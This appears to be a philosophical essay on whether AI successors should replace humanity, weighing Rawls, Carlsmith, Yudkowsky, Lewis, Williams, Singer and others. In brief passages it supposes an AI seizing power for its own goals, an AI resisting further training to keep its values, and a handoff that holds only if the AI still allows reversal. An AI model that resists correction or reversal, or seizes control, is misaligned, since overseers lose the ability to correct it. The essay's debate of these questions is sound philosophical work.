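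Suppose that one possible future contains 10 billion humans with 80 units of welfare each, and another contains no humans and 100 billion AIs with 60 units each. If only the humans are behind the veil, they will choose the human future. If all 110 billion possible beings are behind it, with an equal chance of being any of them, and never existing counts as zero, each chooser's expected welfare is (10/110) × 80, or about 7 units, in the human future and (100/110) × 60, or about 55, in the AI future. They will therefore choose the AI future. But if each chooser is certain to exist in whichever future they choose, the comparison is between 80 and 60, and they will choose the human future.

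The veil can't settle which of these set-ups is right. Rawls designed it for members of a single society who have a sense of justice, and he doubted that his theory could cover animals.

It is also unclear whether a paperclip-maker should have a place behind the veil. If it is conscious and enjoys its work, as Matthew Barnett suggests in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, leaving it out looks like prejudice. If it feels nothing, choosers who care only about experience can ignore it, since they would experience nothing as a paperclip-maker. But Rawls's choosers want the means to pursue their goals, whatever those turn out to be, so they should allow for the chance of wanting paperclips and set aside some iron. They can't object that paperclips are a pointless goal, because the veil hides their views about which goals are worthwhile. Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure was counting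 blades of grass, and accepted that this was good for him.

One reader of Christiano's essay proposed a similar test, in which people judge a successor by whether they could imagine wanting what it wants if only non-essential facts about themselves were different. The reader admitted to having no good answer about which facts are essential. Anyone who uses the veil of ignorance has the same difficulty, because they must decide whether choosers should forget that they are human, that they are conscious or that they want paperclips.

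Almost any mind that makes plans can choose under uncertainty, but it is much harder to explain why a mind that knows exactly what it is should choose as though it didn't. People do this because they care about fairness, and a paperclip-maker that doesn't care about fairness would have no reason to do the same.

### Idealised reflection

People could also judge a successor by what they would want if they knew more and had longer to think. Some philosophers go further and hold that things are valuable for a person because the person would want them under those conditions. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) writes that this view had been his best guess about ethics, but that he came to doubt it could give him one authoritative answer.

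The view works well for mistakes about facts. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants to make his new puppy happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing. If Alfred knew this, he would stop wanting to make it happy. The view has more trouble with cases like Harriet's. She wants her co-worker to suffer and also wishes that she didn't want this. More information won't settle which desire should take priority, and if we say that the wish should, we have already sided with her against the cruelty.

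Carlsmith finds it difficult even to say which changes count as reflection. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes, and if she doesn't, she may think it brainwashes people. It isn't obvious whether her ideal self has read the book.

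The order in which people learn things might matter too. Someone who read the Stoics before falling in love might end up with different values from someone who fell in love first, even if both eventually knew all the facts. Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to build intricate machines that bounce light around. This "galaxy Joe" says the machines probably aren't conscious, and he can't explain why they would be good beyond saying they are "kind of like happiness". The present Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass, and he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or become an alien.

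People could try to settle the matter by using the method of reflection they already favour, but they may be undecided about methods as well as values. Carlsmith compares this to asking a group that disagrees about voting procedures to vote using the best one. They could instead use the method they would favour after reflecting, but then they need a method for that reflection. A method could also endorse itself, but Carlsmith argues that "self-ratification is too cheap", because someone who brainwashed him into loving paperclips could also make him love the brainwashing.

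This is a problem for anyone who wants idealised reflection to serve as a single standard above present human values, but it isn't a reason to stop reflecting. Carlsmith thinks different methods might converge, or at least agree on a lot. For example, he doubts that many of his ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. If nearly all of them preferred one successor to another, he would have a good reason to prefer it too.

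Correcting mistakes helps with almost any goal, so very different minds might want to do it. But each would start from its own values. Carlsmith's imaginary robot Clippy is programmed to maximise paperclips, and perfect information would only make it more efficient at producing them. Humans and Clippy could both reflect as advised and still disagree about who should inherit the universe.

### A parliament of moral theories

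If people's ideal selves disagreed, a successor could look for a compromise among them. In his handoff essay, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that if there are no moral facts, the AI should act as though it answered to a parliament in which each moral theory had seats in proportion to the share of "ideally reflective humans" who would accept it. In his example, 50% would be total utilitarians, 30% would hold a person-affecting view and 20% a critical-level view.

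Total utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, while critical-level theorists first subtract a fixed level, again 10, from each person's. On a simple person-affecting view, only the welfare of existing people matters, and there is no reason to create extra happy people for their own sake.

Suppose 100 people exist and the AI is considering three plans. Under Crowd, it would create a great many people whose lives were barely good. Under Town, it would create fewer people with much better lives. Under Club, it would devote all its resources to the people who already exist.

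| Plan | Welfare of each existing person | New people | Total utilitarian value | Person-affecting value | Critical-level value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd | 40 | 10,000 with 5 each | 54,000 | 4,000 | −47,000 |
| Town | 60 | 500 with 50 each | 31,000 | 6,000 | 25,000 |
| Club | 90 | None | 9,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 |

Each theory ranks a different plan first. In a simple vote between Crowd and Town, the total utilitarians would support Crowd and everyone else would support Town, so the parliament would be tied. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't specify a voting rule. One possible rule scores each theory's top-ranked plan 1 and its lowest-ranked plan 0, and places the remaining plan in proportion between them. Town gets about 0.49 from the total utilitarians, because 31,000 is 49% of the way from 9,000 to 54,000. It gets 0.4 from the person-affecting members and 1 from the critical-level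 members. Weighted by seats, its score is about 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.56.

Town wins with these shares, but other voters would choose differently:

| Total utilitarian, person-affecting and critical-level shares | Crowd | Town | Club |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.50 | **0.56** | 0.45 |
| 75%, 15%, 10% | **0.75** | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.20 | 0.54 | **0.75** |

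The second row shows the result if an equal number of AIs, all total utilitarians, joined the original voters. Even without new voters, Crowd would win if the total utilitarians' share rose from 50% to about 56% and the other two theories kept the same proportions relative to each other. Different methods of reflection could easily produce a change of that size. Carlsmith also doubts that anyone can choose the best voting rules for such a parliament without further value judgements.

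Minds with very different goals could still accept a compromise if each expected to gain from it, but they would probably disagree about who should have seats in the parliament. Bentham's Bulldog wants digital minds to have political rights, yet he gives the seats to theories that humans would reach after ideal reflection. An AI that wants to make paperclips would have no seat unless some humans would come to share its goal. If AIs instead had seats in proportion to their numbers, they could outvote everyone else.

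## Accepting human values as the starting point

Humans would still set the terms even with a parliament of moral theories. Some writers think people should stop trying to avoid this. They hold that people can judge a successor only by values they already have, and that this does no harm as long as people can use some of those values to correct others.

### Yudkowsky's criterion of improvement

The best-known defender of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a critic who thinks it bigoted to bind the future to the prejudices of one species. The critic would happily leave the future to a galaxy of agents who are nothing like us but care a great deal about their own goals.

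Yudkowsky has no objection to that galaxy. He would welcome beings whose pleasures he couldn't share and whose lives he couldn't understand, but he doubts that we would get them by letting go of human values. His argument is roughly this:

1. People sometimes replace an old rule with a better one, but they need some further criterion by which the new rule is better.
2. A criterion can affect the future only if it physically exists somewhere, and this one exists only in human brains.
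3. An agent that lacks the criterion has no reason to make changes that satisfy it. A paperclip maximiser just does whatever leads to the most paperclips.
4. So if agents without the criterion control the future, any move away from human morals will almost certainly be a change for the worse.

Yudkowsky accepts that "worse" here means worse by human standards, but the critic uses human standards too. The imagined galaxy appeals to the critic because its inhabitants are conscious, varied and interested in their lives. The critic would probably object to a galaxy of paperclips with nobody in it. Yudkowsky thinks people who see themselves as citizens of the cosmos overlook their own values because they never imagine a future bad enough to offend them. Even the wish to welcome strange minds is a human value, and only some humans have it.

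He says the future should inherit our "morals and metamorals", by which he means roughly our values and the standards we use to revise them. Our descendants could therefore reject much of what we believe and still satisfy him.

Step 2 is the most dated, because language models have since learned many moral concepts from human writing, and human brains are no longer the only place where those concepts exist. This makes a good successor easier to imagine, though an AI can represent a criterion without acting on it. Step 4 also depends on how much of the criterion an agent has to inherit. Yudkowsky thinks that losing one part of it, such as our dislike of endless repetition, could ruin the future, but someone could accept the first three steps and still think there is more room for error.

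### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species that cares most about making correct heaps of pebbles. Its members can't explain what makes a heap correct. At first they made heaps of 23 or 29. Then a great leader called Biko made a heap of 91, and his followers copied it for centuries, until educated pebble-sorters began to feel that 91 was wrong. They scattered every heap of 91, including Biko's original. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. It ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

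The story never states the rule, but the correct heaps are those whose size is a prime number, divisible only by 1 and itself. The philosopher's argument worked because 19 × 103 = 1,957, and Biko's heap was wrong because 7 × 13 = 91.

The pebble-sorters in *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* are about to build AI, and they aren't worried, because cleverer creatures have always made better heaps. Fish make none, and the pebble-sorters' nearest relatives make heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect heap of 9. They conclude that even an AI built to make heaps of 91 would see its mistake as it became more intelligent, and would rewrite its goal. It would notice that 91 isn't prime, but that would give it no reason to change its goal. Humans also know that 91 isn't prime, and we don't break up heaps of 91. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that an AI told to make "correct" heaps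 would do better, because it could work out the pattern even if its builders hadn't. That AI would succeed because its builders had given it their own standard.

The pebble-sorters have made progress. Some of their philosophers, the Heap Relativists, deny this and say that opinions about heaps have wandered at random, with each age condemning whatever differed from its own. But given what pebble-sorters care about, a heap of 91 was always a mistake, and Biko's followers could have discovered it by laying out the pebbles in seven rows of thirteen. A society can improve by its own standard even if nobody outside it has any reason to adopt that standard.

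Human values are probably less tidy than the values in the pebble example, where a single hidden rule settles every dispute. Nobody has found such a rule for disputes about how to live.

### Using a mind to check itself

A pebble-sorter who is unsure about a heap can count it again, but someone who doubts their whole way of judging has no independent way to check it. Alston called this problem epistemic circularity. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that it affects beliefs about the world as much as it affects values.

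One of his examples is an urn of red and white balls. You draw three red balls and six white, and want to know how likely the next is to be red. If you assume that the chance of red was picked at random between 0 and 1 and then stayed fixed, the answer is 4/11. If you assume that the urn started with ten balls of each colour, seven red and four white remain, so the answer is 7/11. The same evidence supports different predictions, depending on your starting assumptions. There could even be minds that expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening. They could keep trusting this rule even if it always failed, because the rule itself would lead them to expect the failures to stop.

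Yudkowsky concludes that no argument could persuade a mind that starts with nothing, any more than it could persuade a rock. He therefore uses his own reasoning to examine that reasoning. He would still be using his own judgment if he decided to trust a computer instead.

Yudkowsky distinguishes accepting human values as a starting point from refusing to question an assumption. Suppose someone reads on a sheet of paper that everything on it is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. If they believe the sheet because of the first claim, they can't explain how it could have come to be right. He contrasts this with how people lose their religion. They notice things that trouble them as believers, such as unanswered prayers, without first emptying their minds.

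He says common sense can tell useful reflection from a bad circle, but he doesn't offer a precise test. One reasonable test is whether the process could reveal an error. Roxanne's way of checking her fuel gauge couldn't, whereas people who reflect on their values do sometimes decide that they were wrong. This test is weaker for values than for beliefs about the world, because observation can show that a prediction was wrong, while someone who acts on a bad value may get exactly what they expected. To discover the mistake, they usually need to notice that the value depends on a false belief, that it conflicts with something else they care about, or that other people have good reason to complain.

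### Repairing a ship at sea

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. The sailors can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it.

Philosophers have turned this into a method. Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium* credits Nelson Goodman with introducing it in 1955, in a discussion of logic. Goodman said that we justify an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and justify the rule by showing that it fits the inferences we accept. John Rawls named the method and applied it to ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls began with "considered judgments", which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain. They look for principles that would account for these judgments, then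 adjust the principles and judgments until the two agree. In the "wide" version, they also consider rival principles, arguments for and against each, and what they know from fields such as psychology and economics.

Suppose a man thinks people should always keep their promises. He then imagines leaving a stranger bleeding by the road to be on time for a lunch he promised to attend, and he changes his principle. If he believes it is wrong to humiliate people but sees no harm in mocking a colleague's accent, he might instead keep the principle and change his judgement of the mockery once he learns how the colleague feels. Rawls treated even his firmest convictions, such as his opposition to religious intolerance, as only provisionally fixed.

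The support that beliefs give each other can be merely circular, so Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, required background theories to have some independent support. For example, someone might feel that AIs should inherit the Earth and defend this with a theory that a being's worth comes from its intelligence. The theory adds support to the feeling if they have other reasons to believe it, but not if they believe it only because it would let AIs inherit the Earth.

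### Lewis on criticism from within

C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer, made a stronger claim in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He believed that cultures around the world had recognised much the same objective morality, which he called the Tao, and that nobody could attack it without relying on some of its values.

Lewis imagines a reformer who dismisses traditional duties as mere sentiment but still thinks people should make sacrifices for posterity. He can't derive this duty from facts alone. He can't get it from instinct either, because our instincts conflict and we need some other standard to decide which to follow. Lewis says the reformer got the duty to posterity from the same tradition that taught duties to parents and ancestors, and asks what entitles him to keep that duty and discard the others.

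Someone who thinks humans should give way to happier artificial beings has to answer a similar question, because concern for those who come after us and attachment to our own kind are both traditional values. They don't have to keep both, because Lewis allows a reformer to argue that one precept conflicts with another that its defenders consider more fundamental. He compares this reformer to a poet who changes a language from within because he knows and loves it. An advocate of succession can argue this way, but needs to show that concern for future beings is the more fundamental value.

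In an essay on Lewis's book, Carlsmith suggests that its least controversial claim is that moral argument must give our intuitions some provisional authority. But Lewis sometimes goes further, saying that people must accept the basic principles of traditional morality as absolutely valid, and that anyone who rejects part of it has no right to keep the rest. This is hard to believe, since finding one mistaken principle doesn't show that the others are mistaken.

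Lewis also worried about a future generation of "conditioners" who could give their descendants any conscience they liked. He thought they couldn't use duty to decide which conscience to create, because duty itself would be in question. Carlsmith disagrees. If we could make ourselves love rocks and suffering instead of joy and beauty, he argues, we could consider this and refuse because we love joy and don't want a world full of suffering. We would be using our love of joy to decide whether to keep it, but Carlsmith sees no confusion in that unless we think we are consulting some higher authority. Similarly, he says, we could decide to use "dog" to mean cats from tomorrow and still talk sensibly about dogs today.

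### Whether the abolition of slavery was progress

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", took part in the Atlantic slave trade in the eighteenth century. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes him as a deeply religious man who had no moral scruples about it. He looked back in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously.

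Most people today would say that Newton's views improved. A Heap Relativist would answer that we think so because we share his later views. This is a better objection than it may seem. Suppose a society's values take one step left or right at random in each generation. The typical (root mean square) distance between its present values and its past ones is the square root of the number of generations between them. Values from 100 generations ago are typically 10 steps away, those from 25 generations ago 5 steps, and those from 4 generations ago 2 steps. People in this society would look back and see values gradually approaching their own, and might call this progress even though nobody had learned anything.

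Our approval of the present is therefore poor evidence of progress. A more useful question is whether people at the time could have come to accept a change for reasons they already had. Many supporters of slavery could have come to accept abolition this way. They were often Christians who accepted the golden rule, and they would have been outraged to be enslaved themselves. Many also falsely believed that enslaved people were content or incapable of freedom. Newton didn't have to give up his religion to see that he had been wrong. The people of the time also included the enslaved, few of whom needed an abolitionist to tell them that their enslavement was wrong.

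| Change | How it happens | Could the earlier people have accepted it for reasons they already had? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People abolish slavery | Argument, resistance and testimony from enslaved people | Yes, and many did |
| Courts stop executing witches | People stop believing in witchcraft | Yes, they already thought it wrong to punish the innocent |
| Everyone loves obedience | A government puts a drug in the water | No, though they would approve afterwards |
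| Nobody values friendship | Employers keep promoting people who have no friends | No, because nobody has given them a reason |

People who had lived through any of these changes might call it progress, but only the first two pass the test. The test isn't exact, because manipulation can also lead people to accept bad ideas. It works best when the change depends on true information and on arguments that people can examine for themselves.

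In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), Moody-Adams similarly argues that moral beliefs progress when people gain a deeper grasp of moral concepts they already have. Julia Hermann's *The dynamics of moral progress* (2019) criticises this account as too intellectual and too focused on individuals. The history of abolition partly supports her. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains why the British campaign against the slave trade began in the late 1780s. He credits much of this to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which created new political, moral and cultural values. The golden rule had been available for many centuries by then. So people can ignore a good reason to change until events lead them to act on it, but this doesn't make the reason any worse.

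The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson wants to judge such changes without assuming that our side was right. She proposes looking at how a change came about (*Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, 2023). If people changed their norms by reducing bias or by trying out new ways of living, we have some reason to think that the result was progress. Her main example is what happened after emancipation. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labour, and how freed people's disputes over the terms helped shape what others understood freedom to mean. Anderson argues that such experiments are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone they affect can take part. This counts against Lewis's view that only people who have absorbed the spirit of a tradition can improve it, because the people a tradition treats worst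 may see faults that its admirers miss.

Anderson's test still needs a standard for what counts as bias. A slave trader's profits bias his judgement only if they ought not to affect it. But slave traders accepted in other cases that personal interest ought not to affect judgement, since they wouldn't have let a thief judge his own trial. The test is therefore fair to both slave traders and abolitionists, even if a pebble-sorter would see no point in it.

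### Objections to starting from human values

A pebble-sorter could use Yudkowsky's argument to defend pebble-sorting. Judging whether a change improves the heaps requires a criterion, and that criterion exists in the brains of pebble-sorters. Yudkowsky can accept this because his argument is for humans who have to decide what to do about a successor, not for minds that share none of our values. Humans can recognise that pebble-sorters have a parallel argument and still act on human values, just as a chess player can recognise that her opponent has equally good reasons for wanting to win and still try to win herself.

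A drawback of this reply is that, if Yudkowsky is right, humans can't show a pebble-sorter that it is wrong about what matters. If an AI tried to seize power for its own goals, people could fight it or bargain with it, but they might have no argument it would accept. Human values do give us reasons to treat such minds well, though. Carlsmith imagines a peaceful, law-abiding person who loves paperclips and stacks boxes of them in her backyard. He thinks we should respect her boundaries and not reprogram her to be more like us.

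A more troubling objection is that if people start with bad judgements, reflection may only make those judgements consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who sincerely believes that killing at random is a moral duty. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that this person no more discredits the method than a scientist who still believes in creationism after considering all the evidence discredits science. That reply is less reassuring when most people share the error. In a 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

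Defenders of reflective equilibrium can treat this finding as one more thing to consider and correct for. But Peter Singer complains that a method that can absorb every criticism is nearly empty. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, also doubts that the method can do everything philosophers expect of it, and asks where people can turn if internal criticism isn't enough.

People may have no way to detect an error that fits perfectly with everything else they believe and want. Many anti-realists would deny that this is an error, but realists would say it is, and Street's evolutionary challenge gives them reason to fear that we have made such errors. An outside standard wouldn't obviously help, because we would have to use the same judgement to recognise it.

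Humans also disagree about values, so it isn't clear whose values Yudkowsky wants the future to inherit. Two people can follow Rawls's method carefully and reach opposite conclusions. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that they find out where they diverged, in case one of them made a mistake. If neither did, he thinks both conclusions might be equally justified. That is awkward for people who have to agree on one successor.

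Rawls later argued that people with different religions and moral theories can support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. In the same way, a Catholic and a utilitarian could both reject a successor that tortured people for fun. They would find it much harder to agree on what a successor should do with a billion empty galaxies, so their shared values may be enough to rule out many successors but not to choose one.

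### Lock-in, drift and guided change

People also disagree with their ancestors, and their descendants will presumably disagree with them. Bentham's Bulldog argues in his handoff essay that, over very long periods, human values will either stay roughly the same or change. To keep them the same, someone would have to lock them in, which would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing every later society to share their values. If they change, they will eventually become alien to us whether or not AIs are in charge. He concludes that alien values aren't a special drawback of handing control to reflective AIs.

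Carlsmith considers locking in only the most important values and letting the rest drift, but notes that the same dilemma arises for those values. People also cannot escape responsibility by letting nature decide. He points out that nature also produced smallpox and parasitic wasps.

Values must either stay the same or change, but Bentham's Bulldog mostly describes drift as a narrower kind of change, in which the values that are best at spreading replace the others. The loss of friendship in the table is an example. Abolition was different because its supporters could give reasons that their opponents had grounds to accept. Change guided by such reasons avoids both the tyranny of lock-in and the aimlessness of drift. It might still lead to a future we would find alien, but Yudkowsky wouldn't object if our standards for improvement had led there.

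Bentham's Bulldog also favours guided change. He disagrees with people who want humans to stay in charge about who should guide it. He expects human values to drift a long way if humans keep control, because he thinks people rarely reflect much or act on what they conclude. The abolition of slavery gives each side some evidence, because people corrected a terrible mistake, but only after making it for thousands of years.

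Whoever guides how values change has to decide what counts as a good reason for change. If the Egyptians had locked in only their rules for changing values, later societies would have had more freedom, but those rules might have left the final decision to the pharaoh. People could make the rules revisable too, as Yudkowsky's metamorals might allow, but then they couldn't guarantee where the changes would lead. Suppose each generation has reasons to drop 5% of the values it inherits, and no later generation recovers them. About 36% of the original values would remain after 20 generations, and less than 1% after 100. The result might horrify the first generation even if every change seemed reasonable to the people who made it.

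Carlsmith distinguishes guidance from conditioning partly by whether people consent to an influence, understand it and are free to avoid it. The method also matters. He is happy for someone to try to change his values with thought experiments, but not with gradient descent, the procedure developers use to adjust an AI's settings during training. These conditions are harder to apply to young children because they have few settled values to consult, and parents inevitably help to create their children's values. Developers of a successor would be in a similar position at first. But if the AI developed values of its own during training and didn't want to lose them, Carlsmith thinks further adjustments could start to resemble brainwashing.

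Bentham's Bulldog recommends that any early handoff be reversible, through a legal process like a constitutional convention. He adds that keeping humans in charge isn't automatically safer, because humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. Reversibility would let people act if the AI's changes stopped making sense to them, but only if they noticed in time and the AI still let them reverse the handoff.

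## Loyalty to humanity without a neutral reason

Someone who judges successors by human values, as Yudkowsky recommends, may have to welcome one that satisfies those values better than people do. In *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published after his death in 2003, the British philosopher Bernard Williams gave people grounds to refuse such a successor out of loyalty to other humans. The lecture is mostly about animals and doesn't mention AI, but it ends with aliens who are wiser and kinder than we are and might conclude that we should be removed.

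### Williams's argument

Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which human activities could be important or unimportant, though they can still matter from ours. He thinks several earlier writers made the same mistake of assuming that humans have some definite degree of importance in the universe. Renaissance writers who celebrated human dignity thought our importance was very high. Martin Luther thought humans were wretched sinners, but also that their sinfulness was a central concern of God's. Bertrand Russell dwelt on how tiny and short-lived we are, as though this showed that we have little importance.

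Williams says that people who put humans first need only think that humans are more important *to us*. This answers the complaint that they must believe humans are more important than other creatures in absolute terms.

Critics then ask for a reason, because without one the preference looks like racism or sexism, a comparison Shiller also makes. Williams replies that when racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they seldom just said "she's a woman". They made claims about women's intelligence or character, which were false and helped to keep men in power. He argues that our concern for humans doesn't depend on claims like these. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking anything else about them, and we aren't secretly relying on some further fact about language or culture. Williams admits that this concern might still be a deeper prejudice.

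Williams then asks what the critics would put in its place. Peter Singer thinks killing a person is especially serious because of characteristics such as self-awareness, rationality and autonomy, and he would check for these in each individual. If these characteristics matter because people value them, being human has the same support, because people value that too. If they matter because the universe is simply better for containing rational beings, the argument again depends on the cosmic point of view. Williams points out that the variety of insects is as spectacular as anything in evolution, and nothing outside us prefers our achievements to theirs.

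Critics of succession argue similarly when they say that its advocates rely on human standards. Williams adds that if a standard like rationality is acceptable despite its human source, so is loyalty to humanity. However, this shows only that the two start with equal standing. People can value both and later decide, for reasons they already accept, that one deserves less weight.

Williams also attacks the ideal observer, the perfectly informed and impartial judge whom some philosophers use to correct our biases. He considers a version that feels all the suffering in the world as vividly as we feel our own. He thinks this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really let it guide them would destroy the planet if they could. We can't care equally about all suffering, he says, and our sanity depends on this. He still thinks we have reason to extend our sympathy to animals, but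 as part of a humane life rather than to meet a demand from outside it.

Finally, he imagines several kinds of alien. Some have faces that seem to seethe with worms, but turn out to be benevolent and want to live rather closely with us. Others look pleasant and are much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. In the most extreme version, they study our history and conclude that our prejudices are incurable, and that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone.

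Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters. The resisters might organise under a slogan like "Stand up for human beings", much as Basque separatists appeal to Basque identity. He concludes that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have. We never need to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth could reply by appealing to its own species.

The collaborators would argue from principles that humans and aliens share. Those principles might imply only that the two species should keep their distance. But if they justify removing our prejudices, they might also justify removing us. A collaborator who objected to this couldn't be sure the objection wasn't another prejudice. Williams says the only question left by then is "Which side are you on?"

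### Singer and the happier aliens

In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams and quotes Singer's 2009 reply to him, in which Singer says he is on the side that does what is right. Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find that removing us was the only way to avoid much greater misery. But if that were so, he thinks the courageous response would be to reject our tribal instincts and accept the judge's conclusion.

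The economist Tyler Cowen later put a similar case to Singer in an interview, in which aliens are coming who may do away with us and could be happier on Earth than we are. Cowen said he didn't know any utilitarians who would fight on the aliens' side, and Singer replied that Cowen had just met one. At first Singer assumed that the aliens were wise and gave full weight to human interests. Cowen then dropped that assumption and supposed only that they were happier, with less stress and depression. Singer still sided with them, because their victory would produce more happiness overall.

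Cowen asked how anyone could know there is a universal good. Singer replied that calling the aliens happier already assumes a common scale, and that without one he wouldn't know what to do. He didn't object to supporting a football team that doesn't especially deserve to win, but he thought that kind of loyalty was out of place when everything was at stake.

Some people object that Singer's policy would make the world worse. If two people met and the less happy one always signed over their property and died, life would be lonely and uncaring. Singer could answer that a utilitarian would count those effects and reject the policy. This answer works well for a rule that people would follow every day, but less well for an alien invasion that happens once.

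When Singer talks about the side that does what is right, he assumes that rightness doesn't depend on anyone's side. Williams denies this. But a utilitarian can do without that assumption and just care more about happiness than about humanity. Grau accepts that Williams has no real argument against such a utilitarian, and can only point out that their values have no firmer foundation than his own.

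Singer also thinks Williams misdescribed the ideal observer. Singer wants to increase happiness as well as reduce suffering, and he says only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who counted both to want the planet destroyed. Grau replies that anyone who really took on the world's suffering would find little consolation in its pleasures. He cites Alyosha in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who says he wouldn't agree to make humanity happy if it required torturing one small child to death.

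Grau is probably right that no sane person could bear to be this observer. But feeling all *human* suffering would also be too much for anyone to bear, so the argument gives no special support to loyalty to humans. A fair judge also doesn't have to feel everything, just as a health minister can compare two epidemics without sharing each patient's pain.

### Savulescu on racism and reasons

In 2010 Julian Savulescu, whose principle of procreative beneficence resembles Shiller's argument, published a longer criticism. He says it is only an accident that racists offer bad justifications. They could treat race as a basic reason, just as Williams treats humanity, and people who favour humans could offer bad justifications too, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked in practice and never claimed that the difference proved his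 case. That is a fair defence of Williams, but it doesn't answer Savulescu's main point that an attachment can be basic and still be wrong.

Williams also argues that animals can't ask us to justify how we treat them, so the only question we can have about them is how we should treat them. He says that a white man who thinks this is the only question about women or people of colour is already prejudiced, and that anyone who took the same attitude to intelligent aliens would be seriously underestimating the problem. An AI that can argue its own case could also ask us to justify how we treat it, so this part of his defence is much weaker when applied to favouring humans over such an AI than to favouring them over pigs.

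Savulescu also disagrees with Williams about where reasons come from. He holds that pain gives us a reason to relieve it because it is bad, whether or not we care. He objects that on Williams's view, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau replies that Williams's view allows for more reasons than this suggests. For Williams, people have a reason to do something if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what already moves them, including their loyalties, emotional habits and projects. An indifferent father might come to care about his daughter if he thought about her properly, in which case he already has a reason to care about her. Grau adds that even if some reasons are independent of what moves us, a reason to care about humanity might be one of them, so Savulescu would need more than his theory of reasons to refute Williams.

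Savulescu's other main objection is that species is arbitrary, because it is just a matter of chromosomes or who can interbreed with whom. He thinks we wouldn't much mind if we found out that half the people we know are made of silicon, so species can't be what matters to us. Grau agrees that we wouldn't mind, but thinks this shows only that we don't care about the biologist's definition. In the ordinary sense of "human being", which is older than genetics, our silicon neighbours would still be human beings.

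This is a good reply, but it makes loyalty to humanity less useful for resisting succession. If the ordinary idea of a human being can extend to silicon neighbours, it might one day extend to AIs who have lived among us for generations.

Grau illustrates the ordinary idea with an example from the philosopher Cora Diamond, who pointed out in 1978 that we don't eat our dead. A corpse can't reason or suffer, so it is hard to explain this custom with a theory based only on such capacities. Jeff McMahan accepts that the custom is hard to justify on a theory like his, but asks whether that counts against the theory or against the custom. Critics of Williams can ask the same about all our special treatment of humans.

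In the extreme alien case, Savulescu says people could resist out of self-interest, much as a soldier might have good reason to desert even if duty required him to stay. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether resistance could be *morally* justified. Savulescu also allows that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Grau claims that being human can count morally but doesn't try to say how much, so he leaves open whether a successor could ever be good enough to outweigh loyalty.

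### How much loyalty permits

McMahan wrote his doctoral thesis under Williams and has been a vegetarian since before he studied philosophy. In *Bernard Williams*, he recalls that he used to assume his supervisor must have good arguments for eating meat, and that he found the lecture a profound disappointment.

McMahan has two objections. The first is that special relationships give us stronger reasons to help, but hardly affect our reasons not to harm. A father has much more reason to rescue his own child than a stranger's, but almost as much reason not to kill the stranger's child as his own. The second is that relationships differ in strength, and he thinks belonging to the same species is a very weak tie, closer to belonging to the same race than to being someone's parent.

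In *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, Diamond (2018) argues that McMahan and Singer both misunderstood Williams's lecture, and connects the lecture to his wider criticism of moral theory. Williams doubted that a theory could rank our attachments from outside, as McMahan's second objection seems to require.

The first objection is harder to dismiss, but it weakens the case for eating meat more than the case for refusing a successor. People who decline to build an AI successor don't harm it, because it doesn't exist. If conscious AIs already existed and people could stay in charge only by confining or destroying them, loyalty alone wouldn't justify doing so.

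### Recent defenders of human partiality

In 2015, Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist. According to *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human". This is roughly Williams's position, stated without a philosophical argument.

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery defends it at more length in *Why I Am Not a Successionist* (2025). She agrees with her opponents that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She wouldn't let anyone sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people.

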